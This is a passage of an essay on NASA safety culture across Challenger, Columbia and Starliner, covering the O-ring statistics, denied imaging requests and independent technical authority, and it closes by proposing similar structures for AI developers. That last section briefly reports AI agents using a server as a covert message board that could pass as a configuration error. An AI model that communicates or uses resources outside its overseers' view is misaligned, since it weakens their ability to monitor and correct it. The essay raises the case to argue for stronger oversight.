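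The commission found that managers had compared only the seven flights with damage, which took place at temperatures between 53°F and 75°F and showed no clear pattern. Including the undamaged flights reveals one, because all four flights below 66°F had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

Suppose temperature made no difference, so that any seven of the 24 flights were equally likely to have damage. There are 346,104 ways to choose seven flights from 24. In 1,140 of them the seven include all four cold flights, because the remaining three can be any of the 20 warm ones. The chance of the actual split is therefore

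1,140 / 346,104 ≈ 0.3%.

This is a standard calculation, known as Fisher's exact test, and someone could have done it by hand that evening. The flight-by-flight record published by the Rogers Commission makes it possible to check how much the answer depends on what one counts:

| Flights and joints counted | Cold flights with damage | Warm flights with damage | Chance if temperature did not matter |
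|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 flights, joints between segments | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 | 0.3% |
| The same, without a flight whose boosters sank | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 | 0.4% |
| Only the 15 flights after NASA raised the leak-test pressure | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 | 1.1% |
| All flights with recovered boosters, joints at the nozzle included | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 | 11% |

The third row shows that the pattern remains among flights that had the same leak test. This comparison matters because engineers suspected that a stronger test, which NASA introduced on these joints in early 1984, blew holes in the putty protecting the rings. All four cold flights came after that change, so the test, rather than the cold, might have caused their damage.

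The last row is less clear-cut, because a manager who counted every joint could honestly have said that the link with temperature might be chance. Counting only the joints between segments is still the better choice, since Thiokol had identified them as the greatest potential risk in August 1985, months before anyone argued about this launch. The dividing line between cold and warm is harder to justify, because the commission chose it after seeing the data.

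These figures don't give the probability that a joint would fail. All 24 earlier flights had returned safely, and Challenger's joints were at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than any in the record. The data could show that cold made damage more likely, but not how much worse the damage would be at that temperature. That uncertainty was a good reason to wait for a warmer day.

Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting data, argued that Thiokol's engineers had the information they needed but failed to display it clearly. *Representation and Misrepresentation*, an essay defending the engineers, objects that he blamed them without being sure of his facts. The engineers had about six hours between their first meeting on the forecast and the main call. NASA's managers, whose job included questioning a contractor's analysis, could also have asked about the undamaged flights.

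### Columbia: three requests for images

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing 82 seconds after lift-off. NASA's analysts saw the impact on film the next day, but the film did not show the damage, so engineers estimated it with a computer model. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for.

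During the first six days of the mission, staff asked three times for pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit. One manager, Wayne Hale, called the Defense Department, whose representative began looking for suitable equipment. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had the work stopped. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers still wanted images but gave up trying to show that their request was "mandatory". To get the images, they had to prove that there was a danger, which they couldn't do without the images.

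The engineers were asking only for someone to look for damage, not to end the mission. But managers had already decided that the strike was a maintenance problem and that nobody could repair serious damage anyway. In the earlier model, they had set *r*, the share of the harm that acting could prevent, at zero. The board found that they had not studied whether this was true.

They also had a deadline, because NASA's leaders wanted to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and the shuttle schedule had no slack left. Most of Ham's questions about the foam concerned whether it would delay the next flight. Columbia broke up on its way home on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven.

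After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission recommended that NASA create a safety office with direct authority across the agency, independent of its programmes. NASA created a safety office in July 1986 but did not give it that authority, and local safety staff still got most of their money from the programmes they checked. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one safety official represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at once, and had to assess his own work independently. Safety staff at the meetings about Columbia's wing were largely silent.

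### Normalization of deviance

According to the sociologist Diane Vaughan, managers stopped seeing such warnings as warnings because of the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually redefine something abnormal as normal. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises her idea. Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia report that compares the two accidents.

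The O-rings fit her account well, because each safe return with a damaged ring made the next flight with damage easier to approve. The designers expected no damage from hot gas. When a ring came back in 1981 with erosion 0.053 inches deep, engineers began working out how much was tolerable. By 1984 they accepted possible erosion of 0.090 inches, because a ring had sealed in a laboratory test with 0.095 inches missing.

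NASA's handling of foam loss followed a similar course over 22 years. In October 2002 a piece of foam struck a booster, and managers recorded the event as an "action" to follow up instead of a more serious "In-Flight Anomaly". The follow-up was not due until after the next launch, and Columbia flew two launches after the strike.

A serious objection to Vaughan's account is that many of the people closest to the O-rings never accepted the damage as normal. Engineers at NASA had called the joint's design unacceptable in the late 1970s. In October 1985 Robert Ebeling of Thiokol began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" He told colleagues that the company should not ship any more boosters until it had fixed the joint. On the night before the launch, the engineers warned of the danger but lost the argument. That looks more like managers overruling staff under pressure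 from a customer than a shared failure to see the danger.

Both explanations are partly true, and they apply to different decisions. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable continuing to fly in normal conditions, so even he had accepted some damage. Normalization helps explain why the shuttle was still flying in January 1986, but it explains much less about the decision to launch that morning.

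The remedies differ too. If a whole team has come to see a problem as normal, giving one member a veto will not help, because nobody will use it. The organisation needs an outsider to decide what counts as abnormal. If the engineers see the danger but their managers overrule them, the engineers need a veto, or a route to someone who has one.

### The authority NASA built

The Columbia board recommended a single body that would set the shuttle's technical standards and have sole power to waive them. It would also decide which events were anomalies, analyse trends and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

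Under that system, Mulloy could not have waived the launch constraint on the O-rings himself, and Ham's colleagues could not have recorded a foam strike as a routine action.

The board's main model was the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. Its director serves at least eight years, so a director who delays a ship will probably still be in the job after the complaints have ended. The board also admired the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the Air Force, and reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with those checks, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. Some of that gap may reflect differences in rockets and budgets, so it probably overstates the effect of independent checking.

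NASA began with a centre of specialists who could test and review any programme's work. NASA (2004) described this new NASA Engineering and Safety Center in its plan for applying the lessons of Columbia to the space station. Without such a group, a safety officer who doubts a programme's analysis has to rely on the programme for a second one. The agency then developed the wider system of technical authority, which works in three main ways:

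- *Reporting and money.* Separate chains of technical authorities cover engineering, safety and health. They run up to senior officials at headquarters, and the project does not pay their salaries.
- *Approval.* Before a project accepts a remaining risk to safety, the relevant technical authority must agree. If people could be hurt, those taking the risk or their representatives must consent, and the project's manager must formally accept it.
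- *Dissent.* If a technical authority and a manager cannot agree, they take the dispute to the next level together, and then higher if necessary. The final appeal is to the administrator's office. Other staff can also raise a formal dissent.

The rule on consent would have mattered in 1986. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Rogers Commission, compared the O-ring dispute to a two-hour argument about whether an airliner's wing might fall off, and told Mulloy, "I think I would tell the pilot."

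The dissent process makes it harder for someone like Reinartz to keep a dispute at his own level, but it does not always stop the work. The rules call for resolving the dispute before acting whenever possible. A manager who has informed the level above can still go ahead during the appeal. That is sensible when engineers can change the design later, but it offers little protection just before a launch, unless the action also needs a technical authority's approval.

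Some observers doubted that a new structure would be enough. In remarks published by SpaceRef, reviewers of the shuttle's return to flight credited the workforce with carrying out individual recommendations, but thought NASA's leaders had missed chances to deal with the dysfunctional behaviour behind both accidents.

### Starliner: an empty return

Boeing's Starliner capsule took off with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on June 5, 2024. NASA had planned a stay of eight to 14 days at the space station. On the way there, helium leaked from the propulsion system and five of the capsule's 28 small steering thrusters shut down. The crew and flight controllers got four of them working again, and the capsule docked safely.

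NASA and Boeing spent the next 11 weeks trying to find out whether the thrusters would work on the way home. In ground tests, heat made a seal inside a thruster swell and restrict the flow of propellant. The swelling did not fully explain why thrusters in orbit had recovered, and nobody could inspect those thrusters because that part of the capsule burns up on re-entry. Boeing considered Starliner safe to carry its crew home, but some NASA engineers were not convinced.

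NASA's leaders publicly acknowledged the disagreement in early August, and they brought in propulsion specialists from other NASA centres to examine the data. At the final review on August 24, they polled the NASA organisations involved, all of which favoured bringing the capsule back empty. In 1986 the contractor had wanted to wait but gave way to NASA's managers. This time Boeing was confident in its capsule and ready to proceed, and NASA refused.

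Starliner landed safely without its crew in early September, but the landing does not show that NASA was too cautious. Even if the chance of losing the capsule had been one in 20, which is far too high for a crew, a safe landing would still have been 95% likely.

#### The 2026 investigation

NASA published an investigation of Starliner's crewed test flight on February 19, 2026, and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) notes that Challenger and Columbia have the same classification, although nobody was hurt on Starliner. Investigators blamed NASA's leadership and culture as well as the hardware. Military+Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) lists "qualification gaps" among the causes, meaning the hardware had not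 been fully proven fit for its job.

These findings make the August decision look less like the product of a healthy system. According to Republic World's *Technical Difficulties Apparent* (2026), investigators described breakdowns in communication and unprofessional conduct during the mission. People had a formal way to disagree, but a dissent process works badly when colleagues don't trust one another, because those who raise doubts then suffer for it personally.

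There was also pressure to make Starliner succeed. NASA wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, so that a problem with SpaceX's Dragon capsule would not leave it without transport. According to *NASA Releases Starliner Test Findings, Declares Type A Mishap*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said this goal influenced engineering and operational decisions. Because the goal was partly about safety, the pressure may have been harder to recognise than pressure to meet a sales target.

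### Design, memory or a spare seat

The new design probably helped in August. NASA had engineers who could question Boeing's analysis without risking their project's budget, and who could vote no in a poll. Thiokol's engineers could do neither in 1986, when only the votes of four managers counted.

Bill Nelson, NASA's administrator in 2024, also had a personal connection to the accidents. He had flown on the last shuttle mission before Challenger, in January 1986. It was one of the four cold flights in the table, launched at 58°F, and one of its O-rings was damaged. When Nelson announced the Starliner decision, he cited the two lost shuttles and a culture in which people could not bring information forward.

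But NASA had the same independent technical authority and the same painful experience in June 2024, when it launched Starliner with a crew. NASA acknowledged in 2026 that Starliner had also had problems on its earlier flights without astronauts. If either the authority or the experience were enough to stop a doubtful flight, it should have prompted more testing before the launch.

By August, thrusters had failed during the flight, so the doubters no longer had to argue from a theory. Waiting had also become fairly easy, because Dragon could bring the crew home, and NASA launched the next Dragon with two empty seats for them. The decision still had considerable drawbacks. Two other astronauts lost their places, Boeing was publicly embarrassed, and Wilmore and Williams spent about nine months in space, as Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026)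 reported. But these drawbacks were small compared with the possible loss of two lives, and returning Starliner empty removed nearly all the danger to the crew.

The spare seats therefore explain at least as much as the design or the memory, although we cannot separate the three influences from one case. A harder test would be a capsule with uncertain thrusters, a crew running short of supplies and no other way home. In that situation, technical authorities could still insist on an honest estimate of the risk, but their veto would be of little use.

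### A technical authority at an AI developer

The most useful power for an AI developer to copy is the power to classify events. Aldrich testified that Mulloy's project did not count O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the records that would have alerted him. OpenAI had a comparable problem in 2026, when agents used a server as a message board, which could be mistaken for a configuration error. A technical authority outside the research team could decide which surprises count as incidents, and nobody running the project could downgrade one to save time.

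The same person could rule on exceptions. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the company itself decided that an ambiguous safeguard requirement did not apply. At NASA, a project that wants an exception to a technical requirement generally needs the agreement of whoever is responsible for it. An AI developer could similarly require a technical authority's written consent before anyone relaxed a safeguard or replaced a test.

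Separating budgets, as NASA did, would not be enough at a company that pays staff in shares, so the authority, like a chief risk officer, should be paid in cash. It would also need its own analysts, since the Columbia board noted that safety staff often had to argue against people with more information and better means of analysis.

NASA's rule on consent has no good equivalent at AI developers. Wilmore and Williams were trained test pilots who knew the risks of their flight, and the astronaut office could speak for them. Most people whom a dangerous AI model could harm have never heard of the decision to release it. Someone inside the company would have to represent them, and that person would not face the risk as directly as a crew member does.
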